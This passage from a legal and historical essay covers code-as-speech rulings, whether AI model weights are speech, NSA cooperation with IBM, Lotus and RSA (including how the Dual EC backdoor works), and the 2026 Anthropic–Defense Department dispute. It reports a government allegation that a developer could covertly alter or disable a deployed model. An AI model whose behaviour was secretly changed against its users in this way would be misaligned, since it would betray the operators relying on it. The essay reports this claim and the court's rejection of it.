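The 1999 opinion stood for less than five months. On September 30 the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a brief order, withdrew the opinion. Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced that it would relax the export rules.

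The larger panel never decided the case. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling on computer files for making guns, the Third Circuit states instead that the rehearing was withdrawn as moot. Bernstein later returned to Judge Patel's court to challenge the remaining controls. The government told her it did not intend to enforce them against his research, and in October 2003 she dismissed the case because he faced no concrete threat.

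Bernstein could now publish, but no final ruling barred officials from bringing the old rules back. The government had avoided the risk of losing before the larger panel or, later, the Supreme Court.

### Junger: teaching with code

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export his textbook without a license but needed one for the programs.

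Judge James Gwin ruled against him in 1998. Gwin thought that people overwhelmingly exported encryption code for what it did rather than what it communicated, and that a program which encrypts messages was no different from hardware that does the same job. He did not think the license requirement was a prior restraint just because someone might use code to express an idea.

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee, reversed his decision on the first point. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also has a practical function, they allowed the government to regulate it more freely and applied a standard called intermediate scrutiny. This standard requires the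 government to show that a restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary.

The export rules had changed three months earlier, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court without applying that standard itself or deciding whether the old or new rules were constitutional.

### What the rulings established

The three suits left much less binding law than their reputation suggests:

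| Case | Is source code speech? | Is the license requirement constitutional? | Force of the appeals court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | The trial judge assumed so; the appeals court did not decide | The trial judge said yes; the appeals court did not decide | None on either question |
| Bernstein | Yes, as cryptographers use it | No | None, because the court withdrew the opinion |
| Junger | Yes | Not decided | Binding on federal trial courts in four states |

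Judge Patel's decisions remain published, but a trial court's rulings do not bind other judges. Judges may also borrow reasoning from the withdrawn appeals opinion if they find it convincing, and many have. Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in the Ninth Circuit, where Bernstein won his appeal, but they cannot rely on the withdrawn opinion as precedent.

Advocates often describe the outcome in stronger terms. Writing about the 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, the EFF said that Bernstein's suit, which it had supported, helped establish the principle that "code is speech." That is a fair account of the case's influence, but it leaves out how the case ended. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and states that courts have consistently held code to be protected speech, so the government must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, before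 it can restrain publication. Richey's and Gwin's rulings show that courts have not been consistent, and the Sixth Circuit applied a weaker test than strict scrutiny.

A court can also accept that code is speech and still uphold a ban on posting it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, held that code, including object code, is speech when one programmer uses it to convey information to another. But it upheld a ban on posting the program because the ban targeted the code's power to unlock a disc, not the information it conveyed. The court added that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech.

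### The Third Circuit's ruling in 2026

Most of the recent litigation over code has concerned guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let a person with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol without a serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected speech.

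On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected that argument. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. She disagreed with the Sixth Circuit's comparison to a musical score, because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. Nor does something become speech because it can teach people about itself. The law professor Orin Kerr had made this point in criticizing the Junger decision, noting that robbing a bank is a good way to show someone how to rob a bank.

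A person who claims protection for code in the Third Circuit must now show that the restricted use communicates ideas. Judges consider five things:

- The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
- How people use it in practice.
- Who is communicating through it, and with whom or what.
- Its purpose.
- What it communicates, if anything.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files contained or how people used them, and the company had declined the trial court's invitation to add these facts. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether files for printing a gun are speech, or whether New Jersey's law is an unlawful prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) read the decision as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection, since the court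 had confirmed that some code is protected.

In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Third Circuit had created a conflict with the Sixth by considering the code's function too early. In the Sixth Circuit, a programmer's source code counts as speech from the start, and its function matters only when the judge decides whether the government has justified the restriction. In the Third, the programmer must first prove that the code is expressive, and may lose before the government has to justify anything. The petition also cited a 2022 decision in which the appeals court in Washington, D.C., described writing code as protected speech, a point the government had not disputed. A federal trial court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's five factors within about two weeks.

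The conflict is real, but it would probably not have changed the result for Bernstein. He gave the court detailed evidence of how cryptographers use source code, and the program he wanted to publish could not encrypt anything until someone supplied a hash function. The conflict matters more to people who distribute finished, working software. New Jersey filed its opposition to the petition on November 25, 2026, and the Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows no decision yet on whether the justices will hear the case.

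### Are model weights speech?

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces. A computer uses them to turn a user's input into an answer, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Weights look less like speech than source code does, because nobody writes them for other people to read.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes this argument in detail. Someone who knows a little Python can understand the source code for a small model, but even a skilled engineer can learn nothing from its list of weights without running the model or analyzing it with other software. Rozenshtein concludes that weights mainly instruct machines, as object code does, and that the government may generally restrict their distribution. He would still protect research papers and the human-readable code that developers use to build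 models. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, agree that sharing weights is conduct, not speech, and distinguish the weights from the model's outputs, which people have stronger rights to receive.

Those who favor protection point out that researchers share weights for some of the same reasons cryptographers share code. They want colleagues to check their results, study how a model works and build on it. In 2024, when the Commerce Department sought comments on models with public weights, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla led a joint comment warning that export controls could interfere with scientific discussion. CDT (2024) added in its own submission that the First Amendment might require officials to tailor any rules. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, acknowledged the argument in its report on open models.

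Rozenshtein considered a version of this argument in which weights count as scientific data. He replied that even if the First Amendment protects such data, people mostly use weights to run a model rather than to describe the world. His reply is persuasive for a company that distributes a finished product. It is weaker for a laboratory that releases a small model so that other scientists can examine its internal workings, because those scientists are studying the weights themselves. A court applying the Third Circuit's test, which depends on how people use the code, could treat the two releases differently even if the files were similar.

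Another argument rests on the rights of the people who use the model. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) contends that Americans have a right to receive information and judge it for themselves, whether or not a human wrote it. The courts have not resolved the question. According to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), the first judge to consider it was "not prepared" to hold at an early stage of the case that a chatbot's output is speech, and the parties then settled. Lyons thinks that much chatbot output is protected.

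If outputs are protected, a restriction on weights might violate users' rights even if the weights themselves are not speech. Rozenshtein compares weights to the object code of a video game. The code is not protected, but the government cannot ban the game, because people have a right to play it. In 2024 he thought this argument would seldom help anyone who wanted to publish weights, because most people used models through a company's own service and did not need a copy. His reasoning does not apply when the government restricts access to the service itself, as it did with the two Anthropic models in June 2026. Users of a restricted service may therefore have a better claim than a company that wants to publish its weights.

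A developer might also claim that it expresses its own values when it trains a model. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, bases this claim on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles. Özden argues that the government would be compelling expression by making the company train a version willing to carry out mass domestic surveillance or operate autonomous weapons. The argument applies better to a demand to change a model than to an export control, which does not change the model's values.

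Even if a court accepted that weights were speech, the government could still defend a restriction by arguing that it was regulating what the model does, as it successfully argued in the DVD case. It could also claim an immediate danger to national security, which it never did against Bernstein, and a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software would give that claim some force. The developer's best reply might be that the restriction gives officials too much discretion. The EFF calls export controls especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards, and the 1999 panel objected to such unlimited discretion. But the rule against it protects only activities closely connected with expression, so the developer would still have to establish that connection first.

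Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the most important legal questions about AI now concern the First Amendment, but he wants lawyers to move beyond the slogan that code is speech. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes him asking which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the labs could bring such a case. A company has a simpler claim when the government punishes it for its public statements, which are plainly speech. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction on that ground in 2026.

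## Companies that cooperated: IBM, Lotus and RSA Security

Bernstein, Karn and Junger did not depend on the government for business, so they could sue it without risking sales. A company that sold to federal agencies, or needed permission to sell abroad, often had more to gain from a private agreement. IBM made one with the NSA in the 1970s, Lotus made one in the 1990s, and RSA Security reportedly made one in the 2000s. The three agreements differed greatly in how much the company and its customers knew about what the NSA was getting.

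### IBM and the length of the DES key

In 1971 Lloyds Bank of London asked IBM to secure the messages between its cash machines and its computers. Without protection, a thief could record the message authorizing a payout and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM had a suitable cipher, Horst Feistel's Lucifer, and formed a team under Walter Tuchman to develop it. Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, was looking for a cipher to protect unclassified federal data, and asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work jointly on the design.

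The NSA was divided over whether to help. Its intelligence staff feared that a good standard would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the telephone calls of American officials and defense contractors, which strengthened the case for better protection at home. Once the NSA decided to take part, its staff discussed how to limit the damage. A single dominant standard might drive out other ciphers and leave the agency fewer to break. Ideally, the only way to break the standard would be a massive search through the possible keys, which few attackers could afford.

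The NSA therefore helped IBM strengthen the cipher against attacks faster than trying every key, and also tried to persuade it to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits, which made trying every key 256 times easier than with 64. The NSA's proposal would have made it 65,536 times easier.

At a government workshop in August 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 someone could build a $72 million machine that tried every 56-bit key in a day. The table compares that forecast with the DES-cracking machine that the EFF built in 1998 for less than $250,000:

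| Key length | Forecast machine, time to try every key | EFF machine, time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 5.6 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | 1 day | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 256 days | 6.6 years |

On average, the forecast machine would have found about 500 keys a day at 48 bits, two a day at 56 bits and fewer than three a year at 64 bits. Its owner could have read foreign traffic routinely at 48 bits but would have had to choose targets carefully at 56 bits.

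### The hardened tables

DES encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits, which it scrambles in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only part of the cipher that simple algebra cannot undo. IBM published the tables but did not explain how it had chosen their numbers, and critics suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

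Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reasons. Don Coppersmith had helped design the tables at IBM. The team wanted to defeat an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and applied to DES around 1990. It works as follows:

1. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way.
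2. The cipher combines both messages with the same key bits. These cancel out when the attacker compares the two, so the difference that enters a table does not depend on the key.
3. If a table often turns one input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will pass through the rounds.
4. When the two encrypted messages differ as predicted, the attacker can work out part of the key.

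IBM chose tables in which any such prediction would be right at most a quarter of the time. The attacker must be right at many tables in a row, and the chance of being right at ten is already less than one in a million. Biham and Shamir estimated that an attacker would need the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

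IBM's team knew about the attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept its design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

The sources disagree about who deserves the credit. Coppersmith describes the hardening as IBM's work, but Dickie George, a senior NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, said in a 2011 talk, "We had to change the S-boxes" (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). Both men had reason to favor their own side, but Biham and Shamir's independent results support their shared claim that the S-boxes made DES stronger.

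### The Senate inquiry and Inman's denial

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly assisted with the S-boxes. It also found that the agency "did not tamper with the design" and that IBM had made all the decisions. The summary did not mention that the NSA had asked for a 48-bit key.

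In a talk in January 1979, Inman denied accusations that the NSA had intervened in the development of DES and tampered with it to make it weaker, calling them "totally false". The evidence supports him on the question of a trap door. But the NSA had certainly intervened, as the Senate committee had said publicly nine months earlier, and the shorter key did make DES weaker. Inman later told Stanford Magazine that the aim had been to protect people and companies against anyone "other than a country with a dedicated effort" to break codes. That is hard to reconcile with his denial, but it agrees with the NSA's own history. The NSA left the passage about 48 bits out of one public release of that history and restored it in a later one.

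IBM got expert testing and a federal standard based on its own cipher. Its customers got a cipher with no serious shortcuts for attackers, but the short key became a problem because DES stayed in use so long. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted had expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years, but the government did not adopt a successor until 2001. George said the evaluators made no provision for lengthening the key because they had not expected DES to last. When the NSA proposed a replacement in 1987, the banks asked it to wait because they had already spent so much on DES.

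The secrecy also did lasting harm to the NSA's reputation. IBM kept quiet about the tables at the agency's request, which fed suspicions of a trap door for more than 15 years, even though the tables were the part of the design the agency had wanted to be strong.

### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

Lotus, which IBM bought in 1995, sold Notes, a program for e-mail and shared documents. By 1996 foreign customers no longer trusted the 40-bit keys in its export version. Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, said customers had told him to stop marketing the export version as secure and call it "data scrambling" instead, according to *Only NSA can listen, so that's OK* (2007), a reposted article from the German online magazine Telepolis.

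Ozzie announced a compromise at a conference on January 17, 1996. Charlie Kaufman, who worked with him, posted Lotus's technical explanation on the Cypherpunks mailing list. As Kaufman (1996) set it out, the foreign edition encrypted each document in this way:

1. Notes chose a random 64-bit key and encrypted the document with it.
2. It encrypted 24 bits of that key with a public RSA key that the US government had supplied.
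3. It attached the result, called the Workfactor Reduction Field, to the encrypted document.

The government used its private key to read the 24 bits and then had to search for only the other 40. Everyone else had to search for all 64, which took about 16.8 million (2^24) times as much work.

The designers also tried to stop users from removing the field. The recipient's copy of Notes recalculated it and would not decrypt the document if the field was missing or wrong. This check was stronger than Clipper's 16-bit checksum, which a sender could satisfy by guessing. Lotus admitted that someone could still defeat the check by modifying the software at both ends.

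The scheme had no escrow agents, and its design did not require a warrant. It also depended on a single government key, so anyone who stole or broke that key could reduce the protection of every document from the foreign edition to 40 bits. Edwards (1996), in *Lotus key breaking?*, asked how long the key was and whether the volunteers who had broken Netscape's encryption should try to find it.

Lotus was fairly open about the arrangement. Its announcement, reposted as *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996), described the foreign edition's key as "equal in strength" to the American one. The keys were equally strong against everyone except the US government, and Lotus's technical paper explained the exception. But many customers do not read technical papers, and Telepolis found that the documents had later disappeared from the web. Prekrolyjip (2004) asked "Can this be true??" when posting an account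 of the scheme on a Notes user forum that March.

Reactions at the time were mixed. One activist newsletter said Lotus had given way in the industry's standoff with the NSA, and called the scheme a back door. On the Cypherpunks list, Duvos (1996) quoted a message whose writer preferred that only the US government have the extra bits, rather than everyone, but added, "That is not to say that I am happy."

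Ozzie defended the arrangement only as a stopgap. "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Lotus said it still opposed the export rules. After the government relaxed them in 2000, Notes release 5.0.4 gave foreign users stronger encryption, according to a Lotus question-and-answer page, *US export regulation changes*.

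### How Dual_EC_DRBG could betray its user

Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys, and an attacker who can predict them does not have to break the cipher. Computers collect a little true randomness and use a formula, called a pseudorandom number generator, to stretch it into as many numbers as they need. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, was one such formula.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. A computer can quickly multiply a point by a number to get another point, but it cannot feasibly work back from the two points to the number. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. In simplified form, it repeats two steps:

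1. It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate.
2. It calculates *sP* and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the new *s*.

An outsider who sees the output cannot find *s*, and so cannot calculate *sP*. But suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

Multiplying the output point by *d* therefore gives the generator's next secret, from which the attacker can calculate all its later numbers. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but a computer can easily try the roughly 65,536 possibilities and check them against later output. Software often sends one random number unencrypted at the start of a secure connection and uses a later one to make a secret key, so the attacker may only need to watch the network traffic.

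Whoever creates the points can choose *d* first and calculate a matching pair, but someone who receives the points cannot find *d* or tell whether anyone has kept it.

### How the formula became a standard

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the formula's history. Its lead author is the Daniel Bernstein who had sued over the export rules. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key, which would correspond to the dangerous number *d*. The designers could have generated *Q* openly, so that *d* would be hard to know, but Johnson wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

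Kelsey did not see why this mattered. In a draft of the standard he had marked "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from people who knew more mathematics, including "one of the NSA guys". Engineers at Certicom had found the possible back door by January 2005, and a Microsoft researcher, Niels Ferguson, reported it to an American standards committee that year. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST issued the standard in June 2006, although academics had shown that Dual EC's output was not properly random. Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

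In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow publicly described the possible back door. NIST kept the formula, writing that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would have them. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC after that. But it remained in dozens of commercial software libraries and was the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that RSA Security sold to other software makers.

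### The 2013 disclosures and the alleged $10 million

In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *ProPublica* and *The Guardian* reported on NSA documents, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that described a program to weaken commercial encryption. The *Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw in Dual EC. The agency had also pressed the International Organization for Standardization to adopt Dual EC, an effort it privately called "a challenge in finesse". The American delegation to the organization had objected to an entire draft standard that 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved, and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC.

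NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has published *d*, so there is no direct proof that the NSA kept it, but the leaked memos and the NSA's refusal to allow an openly generated *Q* together make it very likely.

In December the Reuters article *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. Menn cited two unnamed people familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. RSA had been a leading opponent of the Clipper chip in the 1990s. Most of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed thought the company had been wrong to sign, but several said officials had misled it by presenting Dual EC as an advance in security.

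RSA (2013) issued what it called a categorical denial, saying it had never made a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator or entered into any contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products". Both statements concern what RSA knew and intended. The company did not deny taking $10 million or making Dual EC the default in return, and it said it never discussed the details of customer contracts.

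RSA confirmed that it had made Dual EC the default in 2004, when, it said, the NSA had "a trusted role" in strengthening encryption. It said that after the 2007 warning it relied on NIST to settle the matter. One weakness of this defense is that RSA had apparently helped to shape NIST's decision. RSA adopted the formula two years before NIST did, and according to Reuters' sources, as summarized by the security news site HITB, the NSA used this early adoption to argue for including Dual EC in the standard. The other weakness is that NIST had itself relied on the NSA's mathematicians.

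Nobody outside the NSA knows how many messages it read this way, if any. The attack was harder in some products than in others because they revealed different amounts of the generator's output, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a site run by researchers who studied the flaw. Other companies had built BSAFE into their products and had to find out whether they were exposed. CERT, a center that tracks software flaws, lists the security company McAfee as "affected". The EFF wrote that it had been wrong to think the crypto wars were won in the 1990s.

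### When was it reasonable to cooperate?

IBM's customers probably benefited from the NSA's help with the tables but were worse off with the shorter key. Lotus' foreign customers got much stronger protection against thieves and business rivals four years before the law would otherwise have allowed it. If Lotus had refused, they would have kept 40-bit keys, which the NSA could break anyway. The arrangement therefore left them no more exposed to the agency, provided the government kept its private key safe.

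Companies may also need the NSA's help to defend themselves. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2015) defends Google's decision to approach the agency after intruders broke into Gmail accounts and stole intellectual property. Critics found this odd because the NSA had been wiretapping Americans without warrants, but Landau thought no other government agency had the necessary expertise.

The argument against cooperating is strongest for RSA, because the company could not tell which of the NSA's two missions the agency was pursuing. The NSA declined to explain either the DES tables, which protected users, or the origin of *Q*, which exposed them. By 2004 the DES tables had proved sound, so RSA had some reason to trust unexplained advice. George told his audience in 2011 that he did not think the NSA was "good enough to sneak things in" without outsiders noticing. Outsiders had noticed the problem with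 Dual EC by then, but the algorithm was still the default in BSAFE.

IBM's cryptographers understood the attack that the DES tables were meant to stop, and Lotus knew which 24 bits of each key it was giving the NSA. RSA, by contrast, accepted two constants whose origin it could not check. It could have reduced the risk by generating its own, which even the NSA had told the standards committee users could reasonably do. A public explanation of the danger appeared in August 2007, but RSA kept Dual EC as the default for six more years.

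## The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

IBM, Lotus and RSA Security could all have turned the NSA down. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government order companies to supply it, but officials are not known to have used the act against the makers of encryption. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose.

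### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act, if the President decides that a contract is necessary for national defense, the government can require any company capable of the work to accept the contract and fill it before its other orders. In 2020, for example, President Trump used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators. A willful violation carries up to a year in prison, a $10,000 fine or both.

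The act also lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. President Biden used this power in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. Companies had to report their plans for training any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second had to report the clusters too. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second would take about 11.6 days at that speed to reach the main training threshold.

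President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the reporting requirement but left the act unchanged.

A company that must file reports still decides what it makes, who can buy it and on what terms, but an order to supply the government takes away some of those choices. The act usually affects timing, as when a steel mill must fill the Army's order before a carmaker's. It is much less clear that the government can also rewrite the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, and that it had never sold Claude without one. The government could have pointed to a clause in the act that lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as defense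 requires. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court decided the question.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that attack without human control. Anthropic could not see how the department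 used Claude and had no technical means of stopping uses that violated the policy.

In fall 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

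On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier could endanger government systems. He would also cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

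Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

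Taken literally, this last ban reached far beyond military work. In a March opinion excerpted in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that under it, a company using Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not have been a defense contractor. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban. It nonetheless led law firms to warn contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

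The formal designation reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile party" in his memorandum justifying the designation. As of September, no other American company had received such a designation, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

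### The argument for military control over suppliers

The government's first argument is about who should decide how the country fights. Congress, the courts and elected officials set the limits on force and surveillance, and voters can remove the politicians among them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A supplier that can rule out lawful uses makes part of that decision, and a commander may have to settle, in the middle of an operation, what a phrase like "mass surveillance" covers. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

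AI makes this dependence more dangerous because a buyer cannot inspect a model the way it can inspect a missile. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly change a future model before delivery to fit "its moral and policy judgments". If so, the department would have to trust the company even with a contract granting all lawful uses. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business", but thinks the military must be able to demand more of a supplier when its missions depend on that supplier's product.

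This is a strong argument for buying from someone else, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. It is a weaker argument for labeling the company a potential saboteur. The department answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' products. But Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem, and Lin pointed out that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. The argument does not support a ban on Claude at the housing finance agency.

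Lin also thought Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied it was a danger. The government could fairly reply that a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and that its unreliability matters more as the military depends on it more. What officials did afterward is harder to explain. In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cybersecurity work, and White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, which is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk, began deploying Mythos that month.

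### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, filing both cases on March 9. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, directly. Challenges to actions under the older law begin in an ordinary trial court.

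| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from a law Congress wrote in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Emergency ruling | March 26: Lin suspended the designation | April 8: the court declined to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August 27: Lin set the designation aside | September 25: the court upheld it, 2 to 1 |
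| Next step | Government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

The San Francisco case also covered the President's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, so Lin had much more to review than the judges in Washington.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic's main constitutional claim was retaliation, so it did not need to prove that Claude's code or weights were speech. It had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the response. Amodei's essays, interviews and public statement met the first requirement, and the government did not dispute the second.

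Lin relied mostly on officials' written statements to determine the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years while officials praised Claude and cleared it for sensitive work, and no document mentioned a supply-chain risk until after newspapers had reported the dispute.

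The government's account of the motive is more plausible than Lin allowed, at least for the designation. Hegseth set his deadline two days before Amodei's public statement, and he tied the penalty to the contract terms without asking Anthropic to stop talking. But the government undercut this account in its own filings by arguing that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract said. If so, accepting Hegseth's terms would not have removed the supposed risk. It is also hard to explain such broad measures as a response to a contract dispute. When asked at a hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

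Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by penalizing the company without first giving it notice of the evidence or a chance to respond. That chance mattered because the evidence was wrong. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. But Anthropic's engineers could not reach a model once the department had installed it. The model could not change by itself, and the department tested each new version before deciding whether to use it. By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim about combat and argued instead that future models might contain hidden changes.

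Finally, Lin held that Hegseth had misused the statute. Congress wrote it to stop adversaries from secretly sabotaging military systems, but Anthropic had stated its objections openly. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He had told six committees that none were available, without discussing any.

Anthropic lost only a few points, including its claim that the President's order violated the separation of powers. Lin barred the government from enforcing the measures and canceled the steps other agencies had taken to carry them out. She did not order the department to buy Claude, and her March injunction had expressly left it free to switch suppliers lawfully.

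### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

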